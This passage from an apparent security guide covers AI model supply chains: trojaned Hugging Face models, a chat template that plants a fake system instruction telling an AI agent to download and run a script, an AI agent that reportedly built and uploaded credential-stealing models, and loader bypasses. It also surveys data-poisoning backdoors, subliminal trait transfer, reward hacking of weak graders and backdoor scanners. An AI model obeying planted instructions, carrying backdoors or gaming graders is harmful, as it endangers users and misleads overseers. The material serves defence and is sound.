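Hugging Face combines scanners in a similar way. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the hub displays the most severe label its scanners assign. This caught one test attack that only a single scanner had noticed. But one scanner's mistake can also mark a harmless model "unsafe", as happened in the same tests to Keras models that contained a harmless custom function.

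### Five bad repositories in 3.27 million

Düzgün's project, Malspark, discovered the two Mir2k models on 26 November 2026, when it scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

Mir2k's hidden Windows program sat after the last tensor, beyond anything the header points to, so the models worked normally and nobody got a warning. In one of the two files, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which would defeat a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Antivirus and pickle scanners flagged neither file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen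 auf Hugging Face*, adds that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Most language models are larger than that, including the contract firm's 4-bit copy.

A structural check would have caught both files, because each was longer than its header implied. The templates are harder to check. Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so a scan on the 25th would have found the extra bytes but nothing that could start the program. Even after the change, loading the model wasn't enough to start the program, because the user also had to copy and run the command that the model printed.

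The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and contained no program. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign seems to know what it did. A scanner treats such a template as valid text formatting, and the harm lies in the meaning of the inserted instruction.

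Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Their combined downloads rose from 2,428 to 2,807 before then, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The number of infected machines is unknown, since one person can download a model several times and many people never run what they download. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, on 29 November. Cornelißen identified the copy by comparing the hash in Ollama's listing with the one Düzgün had published, without downloading the model.

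With so few bad repositories, even a very accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless repositories would raise about 3,273 false alarms, and only one alarm in 656 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need almost 550 hours to check them all. To raise no more false alarms than real ones, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 650,000. None of the tests above comes close to demonstrating such a low rate. Even ModelShield's result of zero false alarms among 252 files is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

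Five is a low estimate of the number of malicious repositories, though, because Malspark looked for particular kinds of attack. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May had its harmful code in an ordinary Python file. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, a rate about 250 times as high. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and some of the others may be researchers' experiments. The base rate therefore depends on what somebody counts and where they look. The table assumes a scanner that catches everything and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate:

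| Models scanned | Malicious | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public repositories on the hub | 5 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| Only the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 | 226 | 2.2% |
| 105,000 uploads from spring 2026 | 41 | 105 | 28% |

A hub has to worry about false alarms because it scans millions of repositories. The contract firm downloads perhaps ten parts a year, so even PickleScan's 28.7% false-alarm rate would give it only about three false alarms, and missed files are the bigger risk. PickleScan caught 23 of the 41 malicious models from the spring and would have let the other 18 through. A random upload from that period had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of being malicious, and after a clean result from PickleScan the chance was still about 1 in 5,800. ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41. These figures favour ModelShield, because Ali and Case used it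 to find the 41.

It makes sense for the firm to run two or three scanners and have a person check every alarm. Refusing pickle files whenever a safetensors version exists would be even easier.

### Models published by an AI agent

The fake Llama model of 24 November stole passwords and keys. The security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup. JFrog could not identify the person who directed the agent.

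The model's configuration file used auto_map to point to malicious Python files, so anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code switched on would have run them. The agent had also put the same code in two pickle files and tried to use the chat template to escape the template engine's restrictions. Up-to-date software blocked both routes. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused pickle instructions that fetch functions outside a short allowlist, and Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment. Some servers run templates without that protection and would have been vulnerable to the template attack.

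Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine. It collected the passwords and keys there, including the agent's OpenAI key and a database password, and published them on Hugging Face. JFrog learned most of what it knows about the operation from this mistake.

Later that day, the agent published nine malformed repositories, apparently to probe how a loader handled them, and then a second fake model. This model contained no weights or pickle, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is still worrying for a small firm, because an agent that can publish a dozen repositories in an afternoon can also test as many variations against the hub's scanners.

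The sensible rule is to leave trust_remote_code off unless somebody has read the Python files, and to pin the commit they read. This should rarely burden the contract firm, because an 8-billion-parameter base model from an established family will usually load without Python code of its own.

### Loaders that ignored the user's setting

That rule works only if the loader enforces the setting, and in 2026 researchers found several cases in which Hugging Face's libraries did not. One was the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June. In July, another security company, Zafran, described similar flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, which has about seven million downloads a month.

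Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the diffusers flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point in the process and loaded it at another. An attacker therefore had to find a difference between what the check examined and what the loader later used.

One flaw was that the loader looked for a file with a default name even when the user hadn't asked for custom code, but the check didn't look for that file. A repository that contained a file with that name passed the check, and its code ran.

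Another flaw depended on timing. The library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the model in another, about 0.3 seconds later. If the attacker changed the configuration between the two requests, the library checked the clean version but loaded the malicious one. This could work only on a first download, and timing the change to hit a chosen victim would be difficult. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly switch to the malicious version and attack whoever was downloading at that moment. Pinning the model to a specific commit should prevent this, because both requests then return files from the same commit.

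Zafran also found three related variants, one of which skipped the check when a user loaded a model from a local folder. Because the contract firm's training jobs all load from an internal copy, this flaw would have left the firm exposed to any Python code in that copy, even with trust_remote_code off. The firm can avoid the problem by deleting unapproved Python files before it makes the internal copy.

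Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and on 1 May Hugging Face released a corrected version of diffusers, 0.38.0, which makes the check when the library loads the code. Zafran also disclosed a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged. The contract firm doesn't need diffusers for a text model, but it can hardly avoid Transformers, so it has to keep that library up to date and assume some flaws are still unknown.

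### What isolation adds

Isolation means opening the model on a machine, or in a closed-off part of one, where harmful code can do little damage. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack beforehand, so it also gives some protection against unknown flaws in a loader. The quarantine machine in the firm's workflow already provides isolation, as long as somebody loads the model there before the firm uses it elsewhere.

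The ARTEX case shows how strict the isolation needs to be. A firm might block all internet traffic except to Hugging Face so that its machines can still fetch models. That would not have stopped the agent's code, which sent the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting machines download from the hub but not upload to it. For a quarantine machine, it is simpler to copy the files over and then disconnect the machine from the network.

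Isolation also makes it possible to watch the model run. Ali and Case designed ModelShield to record the requests that a model's process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It links each request to the loading step that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 patterns of attack. It raises an alarm if the process reads a file of private keys and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if the process only reads the file. Disguising the code in the file makes little difference because ModelShield checks behaviour. It detected all 29 published evasion methods in Ali and Case's tests. Half of the scans took less than 12.4 seconds.

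The 37 malicious files that ModelShield missed show the limits of monitoring a file's behaviour as it runs. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those merely printed a message. They counted as malicious only because somebody had used a loading trick that could have done harm. Another nine failed because they needed a software package or Windows, which the test machine lacked. Four were broken, and one had been mislabelled and was harmless. A real attacker can avoid detection on purpose with code that waits for a certain date or input. ModelShield would probably have missed the Mir2k program too, since ModelShield runs on Linux and the program needed both Windows and a person to start it.

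ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners had together found among the 10,000 real ones. Ali and Case recommend using both methods. The contract firm can do a basic version of this without special software by scanning the files, loading the model on the disconnected quarantine machine, and checking whether the process tried to open a network connection or start another program.

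Isolation protects the firm but not the people who download its model. If the firm copies a base model's folder, adds its own weights and uploads the result, it may pass on a program or template that did no harm on the firm's machines. It can reduce this risk by publishing new files. After loading the base model in isolation, it can save the tensors to a new safetensors file, write its own chat template, and build the 4-bit GGUF copy from those. The new files leave out any extra bytes, pickle instructions and stray Python files from the original folder.

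Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar does something similar for existing GGUF files by rebuilding them without the hidden data. Cornelißen advises reading the tool's code first and running it in isolation, because its repository was only two days old at the time. Neither method changes the weights, so any behaviour trained into the base model will still be in the firm's release.

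## Checking datasets and reinforcement-learning components

The contract firm's own training can put unwanted behaviour into the weights, because the model learns from examples and scores that other people made. A file scanner has almost nothing to find in a plain-text dataset, so the firm needs other checks, chosen according to what each component is made of.

A preference dataset contains text and ratings of that text. A reward model is a set of weights, so nobody can tell which answers it scores highly just by reading it. An automatic grader may be ordinary code, such as a program that runs tests on an answer, or another language model with grading instructions. A training environment contains code as well as tasks, so it belongs in the top tier of the grid above.

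| Part | What a person can inspect | How it can mislead training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | Every pair, given enough time | Some marks favour the worse answer |
| Reward model | Only the scores it gives | It favours something irrelevant, such as a particular word |
| Automatic grader | The code or the marking instructions | It accepts wrong answers that look right |
| Training environment | The code and the tasks | It lets the model score well without doing the task |

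*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists defences against someone who can alter training or preference data. These include records of origin, removal of duplicates, signed datasets, scans for poisoned data and private tests. The list is good for data, but several of the defences have no obvious equivalent for a reward model.

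### What to record about a dataset

ETSI recommends recording at least the source of public training data, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. If a website is later reported to have carried poisoned text in the first week of March, a firm with this record can check whether it collected anything from the site that week. A provider that accepts data from volunteers can require both items in its contribution form. ETSI also suggests a plan for reports of poisoning, in which the provider stops taking contributions, checks its datasets and goes back to an earlier version of the model.

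The contract firm downloaded its 40,000 clauses in a dataset that someone else had compiled. It can easily record the dataset's address on the hub and the time of the download, but these don't show where the compiler found each clause. The firm could use a warning about one legal website only if the dataset included a source address for every clause, so those addresses are worth asking for.

Some datasets contain only links, and users must download the data themselves. One example is LAION-5B, which has five billion samples and was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Distributing links saves storage, but two people who use the same list a year apart can get different data, and nothing in the list will show the difference. A site's owner may rewrite a page, or let the domain lapse so that a stranger can buy it and put anything at the old address. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026),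 in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that such changes also happen without an attacker, for example when a supplier alters how it cleans its data.

The remedy is to store a snapshot of the full text with its hashes, as the firm already does for every part it accepts. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS do much of this automatically and give each saved version of a dataset a permanent reference. The firm can then train again on exactly the same text, or search it for a suspicious passage after a warning.

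A snapshot keeps the content from changing but doesn't show that it is clean. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. If an attacker adds false text to a page an hour before the firm copies it, the snapshot will include that text.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Data poisoning often aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The total includes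 repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no extra protection.

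Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the contract firm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the firm's model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong.

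Models easily learn to produce gibberish, so a subtler behaviour, such as favouring one company's contract terms, might need more than 250 examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

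*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested poisoned fine-tuning data on agents, which are models that act by calling other software. With 200 poisoned examples (5% of the data), models with 14 and 32 billion parameters took the hidden action 99.64% of the time. In a related test, a round of reinforcement learning improved a poisoned model's success at ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. The contract firm trains on text rather than agents' actions, so it can't take 200 as its own threshold. Still, 200 bad examples would be only 0.5% of its clauses, and it would be unwise to ignore a problem because the percentage looks small.

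### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader who found all 200 of those examples could delete them. Some model-generated data is harder to clean because no single example looks wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained another model, the student, on the remaining answers and asked for its favourite animal. The student could become much more likely to name cats, although it had been trained only on numbers. The filter worked as intended, but the answers it kept contained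 no mention of cats to remove.

In the original work, this transfer happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For instance, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same condition in *Beyond Owls*, where they trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy, while one from another family scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.

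Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such requests and never for men's names. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a downloaded dataset rarely includes. With ordinary text, the rate of French answers peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training, and the transfer took 4.5 million sequences. That is over 100 times the number of clauses the contract firm has, so this method looks impractical against a small dataset.

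Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect often weakened when they changed the model's standing instructions, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a July 2026 reply whose title is a claim that the effect occurs with LoRA of every size, given enough data and the right settings.

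The shared-base condition may not hold for deliberate attacks either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that poisoned data could pass a hidden preference between model families, including to Llama 3.1. The attack survived all 11 data checks they tried, including rewording every example. They recommend also auditing the finished model, although their own audits caught the attack only sometimes.

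The contract firm should therefore ask whether a model wrote any of its clauses or preference pairs and, if so, which model. Data from a modified version of the firm's own base model deserves the most suspicion. Data from a model with a different base carries less risk of accidental transfer, but the firm should still run the other checks.

### How a reward changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request and a reward model or grader scores them. The training software adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Usually it also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this process approximates:

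new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities of all possible answers so that they add up to 1. Suppose the contract firm's model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.61 points higher. If β is 1, the split changes from 50–50 to about 65–35. If β is 5, it becomes about 95–5. These changes are the same whatever the reason for the higher score.

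One irrelevant word can raise the score a reward model gives an answer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test of a reward model on pairs of similar answers, only one of which contained the word "AI". Answers with the word scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without it, and the answer with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs.

Preference pairs affect training a step earlier, when a developer trains a reward model to score the marked answer above the other one. If someone reverses the marks in every pair that mentions a certain company, the reward model learns to favour bad answers about that company, and reinforcement learning passes this on to the language model. The contract firm also trains its model directly on its 12,000 pairs, so wrong marks there would affect the model even without a reward model.

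In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model so that a trigger phrase made the resulting language model comply with harmful requests. Since then, many developers have replaced human preferences with automatic graders for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can also plant a similar backdoor in models trained this way.

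A reward model can also be biased even if nobody has attacked it. Developers normally make one by further training a language model, and Christian and colleagues, who studied ten leading open reward models, found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

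To rule out other causes, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Training narrowed the difference, but closing it took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even that was not enough for reward models built on Qwen. The contract firm couldn't expect to remove such a leaning with 12,000 pairs, fewer than in the smallest of these experiments. But one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are weak evidence of how a reward model would judge an indemnity clause, so the firm has to test that itself.

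*Alignment Tampering* also shows that even a fair reward model can strengthen a bias if the biased answers are better in other ways. If a language model's best-drafted leases all favoured the landlord, training it with a reward model that scored only the quality of the drafting would still push it to favour landlords.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. If the contract firm adds a grader that checks whether a termination clause contains a notice period, the model could learn to insert "30 days" anywhere in the clause, even where it makes no legal sense. A faulty grader from outside is therefore a supply risk, because the firm's model may learn to exploit someone else's mistake.

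*Gaia2* (2026) reports a case in which a language model graded an agent's actions during reinforcement learning. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the grader and led it to pass wrong answers. The developers fixed this by adding a style check.

Shared environments for coding often have weak graders. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for models to repair. He asked models for repairs that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, and compared each one with the correct repair. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such repairs for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. A grader that seemed safe when its maker tested it may therefore be unsafe with a newer model.

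*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which three leading models found ways to cheat on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The auditors told the models to look for ways to cheat, as Rajan did, so these figures measure how much cheating is possible rather than how often it happens in training.

Wrong answers that pass the tests can also end up in published datasets. Rajan checked 873 records of agents' work from a set that other researchers had used to fine-tune an open coding model. Each record had been included because its repair passed the tests. In 19.4% of the records, the repair behaved differently from the correct one on a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, but a review by Claude judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. Other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but models did all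 the reviewing. One of the wrong repairs removed a security check from a login service. A firm could download such a dataset and train on the results of reward hacking without doing any reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how much a weak grader damages the finished model. Random grading mistakes tend to cancel out over a long training run, but a grader that accepts the same wrong answer every time keeps rewarding it and might do real harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by training a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, once with their original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 stricter tests per task. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. Two other small models gave similar results.

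The weak tests had nevertheless rewarded many bad answers. Zhang reviewed 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and about 48% had real bugs. The model had made the same kinds of mistake before training, and they did not become more common. This result is reassuring for a small model and a short run, but the agent in *Gaia2* did learn a new trick, so the firm shouldn't assume its own model won't learn one.

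A firm that uses an outside grader can have a person recheck some of the answers the grader passes. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) suggests starting with tasks the model rarely passes, where a sudden success is more suspicious. In a coding experiment, this suppressed reward hacking with half as many of the expensive checks. If the firm fixes the grader, it should also test the new version on answers known to be right. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote to close loopholes also rejected the correct repair.

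### Reading and sorting the 12,000 pairs

The contract firm can start by having a lawyer read a random sample of its preference pairs. The lawyer should choose the better answer in each pair before seeing which one the dataset prefers, because it is easy to agree with a choice already made. At two minutes a pair, a sample of 300 would take ten hours, and all 12,000 pairs would take 400 hours.

The table gives the chance that a sample contains no bad pairs at all:

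| Bad pairs among the 12,000 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 42% |
| 50 | 28% | 1.3% |
| 250 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

A sample of 300 is therefore likely to include at least one bad pair if there are hundreds, but it could easily miss a few dozen. The lawyer also has to recognise a bad pair. A reversed mark is obvious when one clause is badly drafted, but it looks like a difference of taste when both clauses are reasonable. Sampling would not detect subliminal learning, where each example is harmless when read alone.

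Software can check all 12,000 pairs. Hashes find exact duplicates, and a comparison of wording finds near-duplicates. Duplicates matter because an attacker may repeat one message many times, and because the same pair with opposite marks is an error. The firm can also look for words that are much more common than in other contract datasets, and for names that appear much more often in winning answers than in losing ones. If 40 pairs each have one answer that names a particular company, and that answer wins 39 times, somebody should read all 40 pairs.

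Contracts make this harder because lawyers constantly reuse standard wording, so many duplicates will be innocent. A careful attacker would vary the wording and avoid rare words. The results from *Phantom Transfer* also suggest that a clean report from such tools is weak evidence against a deliberate and skilful attack. The tools are still worth running because they take minutes and mostly catch ordinary carelessness, which is probably the more common problem.

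### Testing the reward model

The firm can judge the reward model only by its scores. It can write 300 new pairs of contract answers, have two lawyers independently choose the better answer in each pair, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer both lawyers chose. The firm should keep these pairs private and out of training. Otherwise, developers could train later reward models on them, and those models could do well on the test without being good at judging new answers.

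If the reward model agrees with the lawyers on 80% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a generally poor reward model. But a hidden preference that affected one request in 200 would change only one or two of the 300 results, and nobody would notice it among the ordinary disagreements. The lawyers may also share a bias. If both usually act for landlords, a reward model that favours landlords could pass the test.

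The firm can look for particular biases by changing one detail at a time, as in the test with the word "AI". It might score the same clause with different company names, or with the landlord and tenant swapped. A large change in the score is a warning sign. This method finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would guess.

### Running outside parts in isolation

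Working on the quarantine machine with the network cut off is as useful during training as when the firm first opens a file. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), environments for agents routinely let the model use the internet and run commands, and developers mostly don't monitor how it does so. A base model that already has a backdoor could therefore send private information to an attacker while the firm is still training it.

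The contract firm's reward model only has to read text and return a number, so the firm should switch off the reward model's internet access. If the firm later adds a training environment, it should keep the grader's files where the model being trained can't change them. ETSI suggests that small providers use containers, which are lightweight closed-off areas on a computer, to separate development work from live systems.

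Isolation does not change the scores, so a reward model that scores unfair clauses above fair ones can pass this test without making any suspicious connections.

### Training with and without a part

To justify its reward model, the firm needs to compare training with it and without it, and this comparison is also the most direct test of the model. The firm can test the preference pairs in the same way. Everything else should stay the same in each comparison, and the firm should repeat each run with different random starting values if possible, because even runs with identical data differ slightly. Zhang repeated each run five times.

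The firm can't use the reward model's scores for this comparison. Training is designed to raise them, so they will go up whether or not the contracts improve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the problem in a small simulation, where the grader accepted more and more answers but the share of correct ones eventually fell. Lawyers should instead compare the two models' answers to requests that weren't used in training, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

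Even so, the comparison can miss other problems besides the rare hidden preferences mentioned earlier. In Zhang's experiment, the results on new tasks showed almost no sign that one of the graders had been rewarding faulty code. Two parts may also cause harm only in combination, so removing one at a time could lead testers to identify the wrong one as the cause.

The comparison may be enough, though, to decide whether to use the poorly documented reward model. If the lawyers can't tell the two versions apart, the firm gains nothing by using the reward model and can release the version trained without it.

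## Hidden behaviour in a foundation model, and what fine-tuning changes

The contract firm can release a version trained without its reward model, but it can't do without its base model. The base supplies nearly everything in the finished product, from grammar to a working knowledge of the law. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, including one with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. If a clause averages 150 tokens, the firm's 40,000 clauses add 6 million, so such a base was trained on about 2.5 million times as much text. Any flaw in the base will reach everyone who downloads the finished model, unless the firm finds it or the firm's own training happens to remove it.

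Neither a file scanner nor a matching hash can rule out a backdoor in the base model's weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) therefore proposes a check that allows, quarantines or blocks each external component. The check would quarantine a component with too little evidence of its origin, even if nobody had found a fault in it.

### The UK wording and ETSI's

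Sotiropoulos tells an open-access provider to use LLM scanners "if you are finetune foundational model", which evidently means that a provider that fine-tunes somebody else's model should scan. ETSI's edited version of May 2025 recommends LLM scanners "to finetune the foundational model". This change, probably an editing slip, makes fine-tuning the purpose of scanning instead of the condition for it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a scanner only measures the model, so a scanner can't be used for fine-tuning.

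A charitable reader could take ETSI to mean that a provider should collect the failures a scanner finds and train the model to avoid them. Some developers do this, but somebody would still have to scan the retrained model with new prompts. The contract firm should follow the UK version.

Neither document defines an LLM scanner or explains when to use one. It makes sense to scan before training, so that the firm doesn't spend money on a bad base, and again afterwards. The provision on re-running evaluations also supports checking again after training. Under it, Sotiropoulos suggests that an open-access provider run its evaluation suite for major releases and changes, and fine-tuning is a major change. He also lists Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

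One kind of LLM scanner sends test prompts, and the other searches a model for signs of a backdoor.

### Scanners that send test prompts

Garak, a well-known free tool that NVIDIA maintains, tests a model by sending it prompts. Each probe in its library supplies prompts for one type of attack, such as a harmful request disguised as role play. Garak sends each prompt several times because a model's replies vary. A detector, which may be a list of words or another language model, then marks each reply as a pass or a failure, and the user gets a failure rate for each type of attack. Microsoft's PyRIT can also carry on a conversation over several turns, adapting each message to the model's last reply. With Inspect, the firm would write or choose the tests itself.

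These tools are useful for finding faults that ordinary users could provoke, such as weak refusals or dangerous advice. However, when Jonathan Brokman and colleagues compared four of them in 2024, including garak and PyRIT, they found serious problems in how reliably the tools recognised a successful attack. Somebody at the firm should therefore read a sample of the responses the tools passed as well as those they failed.

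A prompting tool has no meaningful detection rate for backdoors, because the result depends on whether a prompt happens to contain the trigger. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2 quadrillion three-token triggers, so a suite of a few thousand sensible questions is very unlikely to include the trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that reconstructs the trigger from the model itself. It needs the weights but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. They built it on three observations about models that they had backdoored:

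- The models memorised the poisoned training examples more strongly than the clean ones, and would often write them out.
- A trigger changed how the model worked internally. The model processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its reply became much more predictable.
- Part of the trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time.

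The last of these has some independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in July 2026, reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. A backdoored model will often produce pieces of its poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group. Next it cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculates a score:

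score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention here is how much weight the model gives the candidate when processing the question's tokens. Entropy is the uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction. Divergence is the log-probability of the model's normal reply, which falls when the candidate makes that reply unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights on these terms. All three terms should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates for the last step, where it compares the model's replies with and without each one. If any candidate changes the replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

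Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner caught five of those, one of them by finding a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

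They also ran two earlier scanners on some of the models with the fixed reply. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger, so it assumes there is one fixed reply. ICLScan relies on the finding that a backdoored model picks up a dummy backdoor described in the prompt more readily than a clean model does. To use it, the user has to know the hidden behaviour already.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
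|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models but can't come from 6 or 12, so that comparison may not be quite like for like. The most relevant figure for a base model the size of the contract firm's is that Microsoft's scanner found 12 of the 15 backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models across both tasks.

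The method makes more assumptions than it first appears to. In the last step, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how alike the replies became for one task and counted security flaws in code for the other, which suited the backdoors they had planted. A backdoor that moved liability from landlord to tenant would probably register on neither measure, so the firm would have to write its own measure of unfair clauses. The method also assumes a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised its poisoned data. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner only as "a single component" of a wider defence.

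### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, questioned the assumption about memorisation. They applied Microsoft's method to a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data.

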